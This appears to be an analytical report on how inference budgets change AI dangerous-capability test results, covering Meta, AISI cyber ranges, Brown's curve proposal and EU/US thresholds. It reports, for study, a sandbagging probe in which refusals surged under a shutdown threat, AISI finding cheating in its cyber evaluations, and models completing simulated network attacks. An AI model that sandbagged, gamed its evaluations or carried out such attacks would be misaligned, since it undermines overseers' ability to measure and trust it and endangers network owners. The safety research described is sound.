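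Meta gave the refusal result too little attention. The share of hazardous biology requests that the system did not refuse more than doubled, from 2.0% for Muse Spark to 4.6% in Contemplating mode. Meta called the mode's refusals state of the art, which is fair compared with its rivals (Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same), but the comparison with Muse Spark is the relevant one for judging whether the old safeguards still work as well. The mode itself may not have caused the drop in refusals. Meta tested it inside the Meta AI product and suggested that the product's system prompt might explain the mode's lower honesty score.

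Testing inside the product also made some capabilities harder to measure. Contemplating refused every prompt in a social engineering test, so Meta had no capability score to report. In another test, Meta threatened to discontinue the model to see whether it would deliberately underperform. Refusals on the virology questions then rose from 0.5% to 30.1%, and Meta could not fully tell whether the model was refusing or hiding an ability. To avoid this problem with the original Muse Spark, Meta had tested a version without refusal training.

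Meta did compare budgets in cybersecurity. It gave Muse Spark some of the hardest hacking challenges from its earlier tests and spent between $10 and $500 on each. At every budget, repeated independent attempts succeeded more often than a parallel scaffold similar to Contemplating. Google had reached a similar conclusion about Deep Think after accounting for inference costs.

Meta inferred that the scores in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* were already an upper bound on what Contemplating mode could do with hacking tools. This holds only for scores that include repeated attempts using a similar amount of compute in total. The main scores Meta cites, 65.4% and 43.5% on two cybersecurity benchmarks, are for single attempts, so they are not an upper bound for a mode that runs up to 16 agents. The error matters little while Contemplating has no hacking tools, but it would matter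 if Meta offered the mode to developers.

The report's timing is less clear. It describes the tests as taking place before deployment, and its summary ends by approving the release. But TestingCatalog reported on 14 April, seven weeks before the report came out, that Meta AI users had begun to see the mode. Meta may have finished its tests before then or given only a few users early access. Either way, some users apparently had the mode before the public could read its safety results.

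### Budgets beyond the highest setting

A test at the highest available setting covers that setting, but not any gains a customer gets by repeating a request many times or building a scaffold around the model. OpenAI's tests at maximum effort have the same limit. Meta argues that individual users can't adjust Contemplating's reasoning parameters, but they can still repeat a prompt and compare the answers.

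Claude's effort setting controls how much each agent reasons, not how many agents run. The personal blog mejba.me describes "ultracode", a setting in the programming tool Claude Code that combines very high effort with tens to hundreds of parallel subagents. It is not a new effort level for the model itself. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that, in an Anthropic demonstration, 1,000 Fable agents spent 30 hours turning a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check. If all of them ran throughout, the task took 30,000 agent-hours. A test of one agent at maximum effort could not show what a group of that size might do in cybersecurity.

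Faster token generation can also increase how much reasoning a model does before a deadline. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the price per token. A fixed sum therefore buys half as many tokens, but an attacker trying to exploit a flaw before its owner fixes it could fit up to 2.5 times as much reasoning into the same few hours.

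Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate safety assessment for a stronger reasoning setting on a model already on sale, and it is unclear whether it has added such a setting. Its *Release notes* for the Claude apps list no new effort level or higher reasoning limit between 21 October and 30 November 2026. But they also omit the launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the lack of an entry is weak evidence that nothing changed.

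If Anthropic added a stronger setting, it could publish new results in the existing card. After releasing Opus 4.6, it found that the model had reached 11 BrowseComp answers by unintended routes. Anthropic blocked those routes, reran the 11 problems and lowered the published multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

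## How far cyber test results move with the inference budget

Developers rarely publish results for the same dangerous-capability test at several inference budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has published such results for cyberattacks. It uses capture-the-flag challenges, which test individual skills, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. In both, AISI can vary the number of tokens while keeping the model and scaffold the same.

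### One simulated attack, up to 100 million tokens

AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. In most of its recent tests, AISI gives a model 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. That is far more text than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary the model writes, a technique called context compaction.

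In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack by any model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then published a joint test with AISI of two open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download: Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. All these results are for the 100-million-token limit:

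| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | none |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint tested | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | not given here | 3 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not given here | 6 in 10 |

The budget had a large effect on these results. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, reports that no model AISI had tested could complete the attack with less than 30 million tokens. AISI had stopped some of its earlier runs at 10 million, a limit at which it would have recorded no complete attacks by Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 or any other model it had tested. If a developer set a capability threshold at completing such an attack unaided, the choice of budget alone would determine whether Mythos Preview met it.

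A test with a small budget can also rank models wrongly. AISI found that GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11. It then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. A tester who stopped both models early would have concluded that they were about equally capable.

AISI's findings on whether progress levels off have changed. In April, it found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, later found that the newer checkpoint had levelled off. They counted a model as levelling off if its gain over the last doubling of the budget was equivalent to less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five models they analysed on this range were still improving. The newer Mythos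 Preview checkpoint levelled off near the top of the scale, where runs that have finished all 32 steps cannot improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also levelled off, apparently because it was too weak to get further. The analysis used only five runs per model, so a flat stretch could also be partly luck.

Success rates on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges also rise with the token budget, but more steadily. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes tests run with Irregular, a security company, on models released up to November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. McFadyen and colleagues later analysed ten models on the full set of 71 challenges, and all ten were still improving at 50 million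 tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time at 50 million. If the gains follow AISI's doubling rule, each doubling of the token budget adds about 5.4 percentage points, and the model would cross a 20% warning level, as in the earlier example, at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million would report a wide safety margin.

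### A larger budget compared with a newer model

AISI also reports its capture-the-flag results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

AISI had separately estimated how quickly the horizon grows from one leading model to the next when the budget stays at 2.5 million tokens. Its estimate in February 2026 was a doubling every 4.7 months. The sixfold increase from the larger budget is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 doublings, so it was worth roughly

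2.6 × 4.7 ≈ 12 months

of progress between models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend. If the horizon now doubles every three months, the same increase in budget is worth about eight months, which is still longer than the gap between many releases.

For the strongest models, AISI estimates that the larger budget raises the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. This estimate is less reliable because the longest task in the set in May took an expert 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon would extrapolate beyond anything AISI had measured. Mythos Preview had also solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could not improve its results on them. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under that limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

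On the range, with a limit of 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack, while the first Mythos Preview checkpoint averaged 22 steps and completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview would have completed no attacks with a limit below 30 million tokens, so both the newer model and the larger budget were needed.

Newer models tend to gain more from long runs. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Testing with a small, fixed budget therefore understates both how capable the newest model is and how quickly models are improving. An old judgement about how much an inference mode adds to capability may not apply to the next model.

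McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved on earlier generations mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, while token savings were uneven. AISI adds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set. A new model, even one that is clearly stronger on average, is therefore an imperfect substitute for an old model given more compute, and vice versa.

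These results weaken the case for retesting only when the weights change, because a change at runtime can alter a cyber test result as much as a new model does. But AISI increased the inference budget twentyfold and used most of the increase for longer runs. The 32-attempt mode uses its extra tokens for separate attempts, which may help much less on a task where each attempt needs a long run to make progress.

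### Gains and flat results in other fields

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five tests outside cybersecurity. They used the same simple scaffold throughout and let each model submit answers repeatedly. The gains below compare the budget that published results typically use with a much larger one, averaged across the models:

| Test | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
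|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

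The two software gains are small partly because they were measured from an already large token budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these software tests by about 25%. A developer could therefore truthfully call the effect of extra compute large or negligible, depending on the starting budget. The mathematics result is also less precise than it looks, because the researchers used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

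On HealthBench, by contrast, the typical budget was small, but a budget more than 600 times as large added almost nothing to the scores. All six models levelled off within the typical budget. The researchers could not tell whether the models lacked the medical knowledge, the scoring missed improvements or the scaffold didn't suit the task.

Medical results are only a rough guide to dangerous biology. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.5 Pro showed a clear gain on biochemistry questions but none on protein binding. Neither set of results is enough to tell whether a biology score will rise with compute as a hacking score does.

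Evidence from software tasks is mixed on whether gains continue at high token budgets. In March, AISI noted that METR's results suggested that gains might not continue at these budgets for all software tasks. AISI later cited MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model, using up to a billion tokens, made progress that earlier models could not on work that would take an engineer weeks.

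In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) suggests that the raw score is enough if it hardly changes with spending, provided the testers spent a reasonable amount. If the score keeps rising, the measure has to take spending into account. For a reassessment, a flat curve is therefore good evidence that the old result still covers a longer-running mode, at least on that task and with a similar scaffold. If the curve is rising, the old score is only a lower bound.

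### Why extra tokens help on some tasks

Checking answers matters within a long run as well as when choosing among separate attempts. In AISI's cyber tests, the model found out when it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they did not. The 9.3-point figure is still generous, because it counts a task as solved if any submission was correct, even if the last one was wrong.

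Feedback made much less difference on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, where the models could already run code to check their work. Latitude similarly found that a higher effort level mattered far more when Claude couldn't run tests. Adding a checking tool at runtime can therefore matter as much as adding tokens.

Long tasks also need large budgets because they contain more work. For each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 METR software tasks, AISI compared the successful run that used the fewest tokens with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens grew with human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these often matter most in a safety assessment because a serious attack takes longer than a single exercise.

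Results also depend on how a system divides its budget. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. They counted the ten runs as a success if any of them worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 41.7% to 60.6%. On SWE-Bench Pro, it raised the rate only from 67.3% to 70.1%. That gain appeared only at budgets close to the maximum, because with smaller budgets each short run couldn't get far enough.

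Splitting the budget helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A developer that used many short attempts to represent strong elicitation could therefore underestimate a mode that lets the same model work for longer. Google's finding that Deep Think added no cyber capability is compatible with AISI's results because Google compared two ways of using a model, while AISI gave the same scaffold a larger budget.

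Extra compute can't make up for every weakness in the base model. GLM-5.2 stalled with most of its 100 million tokens unused, and the two oldest models on FrontierMath levelled off earlier than the newer ones. A score far below a threshold is therefore more reassuring if it has stopped rising with extra compute than if it is still rising.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyberattack skills as increasingly a by-product of gains in areas such as autonomy and programming. For example, a developer might add context compaction to let a model handle longer programming jobs, and the same change might let it sustain a longer attack.

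### From simulated networks to real attacks

The ranges are easier than most real targets. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also made sure that a path to the goal exists. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. A long run with many failed attempts might have no consequences on the range but get an attacker caught on a real target, so a larger budget could help less in practice.

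For the US models in the joint report, testers switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its developer also planned to release the weights, after which users can choose the scaffold and inference budget. The first assessment of such a model has to allow for the budgets users might later choose, since the developer can't test every mode before someone uses it.

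Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that completes 45% of attacks in the long run would complete three or fewer out of ten about 27% of the time, and six or more about 26% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two Mythos Preview checkpoints could be partly chance, although the newer one also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the older one had failed to complete. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some successes may therefore overstate a model's skill, and longer runs may give it more chances to find a shortcut.

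In the March tests, a capture-the-flag run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never as much as $60. At the average price, five runs of each of AISI's 71 challenges would cost about $3,550 in tokens, before staff and equipment. Costs rise quickly at larger budgets. AISI is trying to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, an approach related to Noam Brown's proposal for safety assessments.

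Irregular suggests judging budgets by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If runs cost $10 each and 30% succeed, each success costs about $33. This figure usually falls at first as a larger token limit lets more runs finish, then rises as the extra tokens go to runs that are stuck. The budget with the lowest cost per success is economical for testers, but it may be too small to show the most a model can do for an attacker willing to pay more.

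Published results often lack the information needed for any of these comparisons. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 papers, system cards, announcements and leaderboards for the five tests outside cybersecurity, and 42 gave no token limit. Token prices also matter, because a criminal group may later be able to afford a budget that only a government could afford at release. None of the reassessment triggers described earlier includes a price cut.

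## Noam Brown's proposal to assess models at several inference budgets

When a test score is still rising at the largest inference budget tested, nobody knows how high it would go with a much larger one. Noam Brown of OpenAI made this his main point in February 2026, when critics attacked Google for releasing its Deep Think update without safety results. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, Brown replied that the critics were missing the real problem, which was that developers and safety organisations had not yet adapted to a world where "intelligence is a function of inference compute".

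In Brown's view, developers made the mistake before Deep Think, when they assessed their ordinary models without asking what a user could achieve by spending more on inference. He noted that most safety frameworks date from around 2023, before extra inference compute made much difference. He wrote that by early 2026, the hardest tests showed a massive gap between GPT-5.2 at its low and extra-high reasoning settings. He wanted testers to ask how well a model would perform if someone spent $1,000 on inference with a really good scaffold. He argued that if they did this routinely, releasing Deep Think would probably not change safety much, except by making good scaffolds easier for casual users to get.

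Brown claimed both that developers should test at larger inference budgets and that a convenient new scaffold adds little danger. A reader could accept the first claim and still doubt the second.

### From a single score to a curve

Brown developed the argument in a June 2026 essay and in several talks, including *The Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), given in April at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR. In the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at another conference, ICML, he proposed evaluating models by plotting their performance against compute. He also wanted safety frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use".

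The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, an edited interview with Brown by Francois Chaubard, gives the example of a developer that releases a model and caps spending at $10 per request. If customers can link many requests together and spend $1,000, they effectively have a more capable model than the one the developer released. With $1 million, they may have a much more capable one. The problem barely existed with GPT-3, because a thousand requests combined were not much more intelligent than one.

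Brown says in his lecture slides that typical safety evaluations cost under $100, while a dedicated state actor could easily spend $10 million on inference. The $100 figure is presumably per task, since a full set of tests costs more. It fits AISI's hacking challenges, where a long run cost about $10 on average, although Meta spent up to $500 on some challenges. A $10 million budget is 20,000 times Meta's largest.

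Brown therefore recommends that developers test at several budgets, report the results as a curve, extrapolate the curve to budgets they can't afford to test, and state the uncertainty in that projection. Liu's *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, a set of notes on one of Brown's lectures, lists what should be reported with an accuracy score: dollars spent, tokens used, elapsed time, degree of parallelism and number of attempts. Elapsed time matters because one system can spend in an hour what another spends in a month.

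### Projecting from small budgets

An invented example shows what a projection involves. A developer tests a model on 100 dangerous tasks at each of three budgets. The model solves 20% at $1 per task, 30% at $10 and 40% at $100. Each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points, so the scores form a straight line when the budget is on a logarithmic scale:

score in % = 20 + 10 × log₁₀(budget in dollars).

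The line reaches 60% at $10,000 per task and 90% at $10 million. The three small tests together cost up to $11,100. Testing 100 tasks would cost up to $1 million at $10,000 each and up to $1 billion at $10 million each, so a developer can only estimate what a state could do.

A straight line cannot continue forever, because it reaches 100% at $100 million and 110% at $1 billion. An S-shaped curve avoids this. If p is the success rate as a fraction, testers can fit the line to ln(p / (1 − p)) instead of p, and converting the result back always gives a value between 0% and 100%. The table compares both projections with a third case, in which the model follows the straight line up to $1,000 and then stops improving:

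| Budget per task | Straight line | S-shaped curve | No gains beyond $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| $10,000 | 60% | 64% | 50% |
| $10 million | 90% | 89% | 50% |
| $1 billion | 110% | 95% | 50% |

The 100% ceiling makes little difference at the budgets Brown has in mind. Levelling off matters much more, and a tester can't tell from the three measured scores whether it will happen. For instance, scores from majority voting level off early, so a tester who measured them with 1, 5 and 25 samples could easily project gains that don't occur.

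A flat curve can mislead in the opposite direction. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor handling of long records can make a model appear to level off. Testers have to rule out limits in the test before treating the plateau as a limit of the model.

Sudden gains are harder to predict. On AISI's main simulated network, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Three tests below that budget would all have recorded 0%, and a line fitted to them would have predicted 0% at any larger budget. Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning, but only if progress on the early steps predicts progress on the later ones.

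The choice of tasks also affects the shape of the curve. AISI suggests that scores rise smoothly because each larger budget lets the model complete another group of longer tasks. If a test set contains few tasks that need more than $1,000, its curve will flatten there even if the model could complete many longer tasks with a larger budget. Testers who want to project to $10 million therefore need tasks hard enough to justify spending that much.

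Uncertainty grows with distance from the measured budgets even if the straight line is correct. Suppose the testers draw a fresh sample of 100 tasks for each budget. Each score then has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. If x is the base-10 logarithm of the budget, the standard error of the projected score is roughly

4.5 × √(1/3 + (x − 1)²/2).

At $10,000, where x = 4, the projection's standard error is about 10 points, so the 95% range is roughly 41% to 79%. At $10 million, where x = 7, the standard error is about 19 points, and the range runs from 52% to over 100%. If the model had solved four fewer tasks at $100, the projection for $10 million would have fallen from 90% to 77%. Using the same tasks at every budget would somewhat narrow the ranges, which would still leave out the larger uncertainty about whether the line stays straight.

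A few expensive runs can check part of the projection. Ten tasks at $10,000 each would cost up to $100,000, and the line predicts about six successes. Four or fewer would suggest that the model's success rate had levelled off, although a model with a true success rate of 60% would do that badly in about 17% of such tests. This check covers only two of the five tenfold steps between $100 and $10 million.

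A framework also has to specify whose budget counts. Suppose the capability threshold is 50% on these tasks. All three measured scores are below it, but the line crosses it at $1,000. For a threshold about novices, the developer might reasonably use the score at a few hundred dollars, while a threshold about state attackers requires the score at a much larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues similarly distinguish the expensive end of the curve, which is informative about well-resourced actors, from the cheap end, which is informative about how accessible a capability is. Without a stated budget, almost any model whose score keeps rising with spending would eventually count as crossing the threshold.

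### What a curve would settle for a new mode

Suppose the developer in the invented example adds the 32-attempt mode, which costs $32 per task. The line gives about 35% for that budget. The developer can run the same 100 tasks in the new mode for $3,200 and compare the results. A score near 35% would suggest that the mode is just a convenient way to spend more on a model whose risks the developer has already examined at that budget. A score of 55% would mean that the new scaffold uses the money much better than the testers' scaffold did. The line would then be too low at $32, and probably at larger budgets too.

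The developer would still have to test the mode, but the test would be small and have a clear purpose. Publishing would also be easier. If the original card included the curve and the developer disclosed the mode's cost per task, readers could estimate where the mode should fall on the curve and check whether it did.

The developer would have to make the release decision earlier. If the framework counted a budget of $1,000 or more, the developer would have to treat the ordinary model as over the 50% threshold from the start, even though the model scored only 40% in the most expensive test. The developer would need stronger safeguards before selling even the cheapest setting. Brown's proposal would therefore spare developers some reassessments but make the first assessment more demanding.

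A curve can also show which capabilities may soon become cheap. Brown's slides suggest that capabilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year. In the example, $1 million buys an 80% success rate, so the success rate available for $100 would double from 40% to 80% within a year. Some of that drop in cost would come from new models, which get their own assessments. But lower token prices would make an existing model more dangerous for the same money, with no new release to prompt another test. If developers reported tokens as well as dollars, they could update the curve for new prices without rerunning the tasks.

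### Whether outsiders can build the same scaffold

Brown's claim about risk depends on whether anyone willing to build a scaffold could already outperform Deep Think. If they could, a company that sells a good scaffold gives attackers little that they couldn't already get.

Mowshowitz wanted separate tests for any scaffold appreciably better than customers could build, and also thought that convenience itself matters. A product that works out how to spend $1,000 well gives a malicious user substantially more practical capability, and the model itself could use such a scaffold more easily. Mowshowitz added that safety cases rely largely on overlapping, imperfect barriers and on attackers not knowing how to do things, and that convenience weakens both.

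Simple arithmetic shows who gains from the convenience. If building a scaffold costs F, each query costs c in inference, and the user makes n queries, the average cost is

F/n + c.

Suppose, for illustration, that F is $20,000 and c is $1,000. A user who makes one query pays $21,000, while a user who makes 100 pays $1,200 for each. A built-in mode with the same inference cost removes F, which cuts the cost of a single answer by 95% but hardly matters to a government planning thousands of queries. A person who can't program and doesn't know whom to hire faces a larger barrier than these costs suggest. Brown's exception for casual users therefore matters for any threshold about help to novices, such as OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

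For skilled users, good evidence supports Brown's position. Meta found that repeated attempts beat a parallel scaffold on hard hacking challenges at every budget it tested. Developers also publish some of their designs. On 11 February 2026, the day before the Deep Think update, Google DeepMind (2026) described Aletheia, a mathematics agent that runs on Deep Think. Aletheia generates a solution and checks it, then makes small repairs or starts again if the flaws are serious. A competent programmer could build that loop around another company's model.

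Google DeepMind also reported that Deep Think's score on a test of olympiad-level proofs rose to as much as 90% with more inference compute, and that the trend continued on harder exercises. The company thus measured performance against compute in mathematics, as Brown recommends, but the model card it published the following week contained no comparable curve for dangerous capabilities.

An outsider who copies such a loop may still lack a good checker. A company that hides its model's full reasoning from customers can still use that reasoning to rank attempts or train a scoring function. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap*, an ICML 2026 poster, that external auditors can't see this reasoning either. That makes it hard for outsiders to measure how much of an advantage the company's own checker has.

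The advantage matters less where attackers can check results themselves, as they can with exploit code but not with plans for growing a pathogen. The replication argument is therefore more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology.

Brown's argument also requires that the base model is already available and has been suitably assessed. Deep Think's February update failed the first condition, because customers could not yet use its underlying model on its own. Even an update that only changed how Gemini 3 Pro was run would have had trouble meeting the second. If developers typically tested at under $100, few models on sale in February 2026 had the kind of assessment Brown wanted. His reassurance depended on better testing becoming the norm, so it could not show that Google's release was safe under the tests of the time.

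### Agents that run longer than a release cycle

Brown's slides consider a hypothetical model that operates for months and can keep a trillion tokens of context, the text available to a model as it works. Brown writes that the only way to know for sure how such a model will behave after a month is to run it for a month. More money alone can't solve this problem, and parallel testing doesn't help much, because thirty agents that each work for one day don't accumulate the notes, mistakes and half-finished plans that one agent would in thirty days.

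Developers may not have time for a three-month test. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, GPT-5.6 eleven weeks later and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after that. A test that started the day GPT-5.5 came out would have ended after GPT-5.6 was released. If OpenAI had waited for such a test before each release, it would have had to release models much less often or limit how long customers could run them.

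Long tasks are also expensive to test. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. The estimate is based only on software and cyber tasks, but it suggests why testers would want to stop a run early and project how the model would perform with more tokens.

Behaviour is also harder to project than scores. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of taking a seriously unsafe action each day. If the risk is constant and independent from day to day, the chance of at least one such action in 30 days is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. But the daily risk might grow as the agent gains access to more systems or drifts from its instructions, and a three-day test would provide little evidence about that.

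OpenAI tested its always-on agents, called dots, with simulated time budgets of up to a year. This can reveal whether a model acts differently when it expects to have a long time, but it doesn't reproduce a year of accumulated work. A developer could instead limit runs to the longest length it has tested and raise the limit as evidence comes in. Customers could get around the limit by starting a new run with notes from the old one, so the developer would also have to look for linked runs.

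A developer can also keep monitoring a model after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. A period of internal use can provide weeks of evidence about long runs before customers get the model. Monitoring could detect some failures that the tests missed, but by then the agent may already have done something harmful.

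### Responses from evaluators and developers by December 2026

Evaluators have come closest to adopting Brown's proposal. AISI now tests leading models at several inference budgets and reports how hard a task they can complete, and how reliably, at each one. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, argued in June 2026 that evaluators should report capability as a function of inference compute and compare models over the same range of budgets. They also said evaluators should state how they divided the compute, since one long run and ten short ones can give different results.

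AISI says it is still unclear whether low-compute runs can predict the results of high-compute ones. Meanwhile, it is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped completing harder tasks as compute increases. This is more cautious than Brown's approach, because the tester keeps adding compute until performance levels off instead of extrapolating from a rising curve. It may become unaffordable for the strongest models, whose performance levels off at the highest budgets.

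Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the maximum reasoning budget for each call to a model and run dangerous-capability tests at the maximum budget they deploy. A company could follow this rule without making any projections, and raising the maximum would make the old tests out of date. But the rule as stated covers less than Brown's, because a single agentic task can involve hundreds of calls, as Piochi notes, and a limit on each call does not limit the total budget a user can put into the task. For models with downloadable weights, whose budget the developer can't control, he would instead require disclosure in the model card.

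Developers have adopted the proposal only in part. Google accounted for inference costs in its cybersecurity tests of Deep Think, Meta compared several budgets on hacking challenges, and OpenAI ran Astra with 64 subagents for more than a day. As of early December 2026, no major developer appears to have published a projection of dangerous capabilities at budgets far beyond those it tested, or to have required such projections in its safety framework.

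OpenAI could adopt the proposal without restructuring its Preparedness Framework. According to ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version already combines cheap "Scalable Evaluations" with less frequent, more rigorous "Deep Dives". The company could run the cheap tests at low inference budgets and the rigorous ones at a few high budgets. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, it discussed monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention testing at several inference budgets.

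In November, Brown's colleague Jakub Pachocki argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity as a measure for shared safety standards. He separates creating a model from later "targeted elicitation", which includes prompting and further training. On OpenAI's own test data, the logarithm of perplexity (lower is better) fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

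The two proposals could work together. Perplexity limits would restrict how strong a model a company trains, and the company would base its assumptions about what users can do with that model on compute curves. Outsiders could check the curves more easily than the perplexity values. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's perplexity values come from the company's internal code, so third parties can't verify them. Anyone with access to a model and enough money can test it at several budgets.

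Pachocki also describes a difficulty that applies to Brown's curves. Perplexity fell steadily over the years, but he says it was not at all clear in advance that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the values where they did.

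## What EU and US state law require when a released model improves at runtime

The EU, California and New York rules identify the models they cover mainly by the compute used in training, which doesn't change if, for example, a product starts making 32 attempts at each request. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026.

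### Thresholds that count only training

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP.

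Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that extra inference compute could break this approach. He drew on studies in which ten times as much inference compute often improved performance as much as three to ten times as much training compute. His rule of thumb, with each quantity written as a power of ten, is

effective training compute = actual training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute.

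Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, and a user runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The 32-attempt mode multiplies inference compute by about 10^1.5, which the formula treats as an elevenfold increase in training compute. With that mode, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 3.4 × 10²⁵, but its actual training compute would still be below the EU threshold.

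Ord warns against relying too heavily on the formula, because the gains vary by task and many techniques stop helping after a certain point.

Including inference in the threshold would create a different problem, because inference compute depends on how people use the model after a developer has trained it, whereas the developer can estimate training compute in advance. Ord suggests keeping the high threshold and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from long inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

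Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reviewed the thresholds in the AI Act, a US executive order that has since been revoked, and the UK's emerging code for frontier AI, and found that none of them covers inference. He also rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at the inference stage. He found that fifteen could use technology already in commercial service, but that they work only if the company running the model cooperates and its users have limited skills. Regulators could therefore start overseeing inference with existing technology, but they would depend heavily on developers being honest.

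Ansari's conclusion that none of the regimes he reviewed attaches an obligation to inference is true of the thresholds but not of everything built on the AI Act. The EU's Code of Practice mentions inference compute several times.

The legal test in the EU is whether a model has "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and exceeding the training-compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In principle, this could include a model whose capabilities depend on extra inference-time compute.

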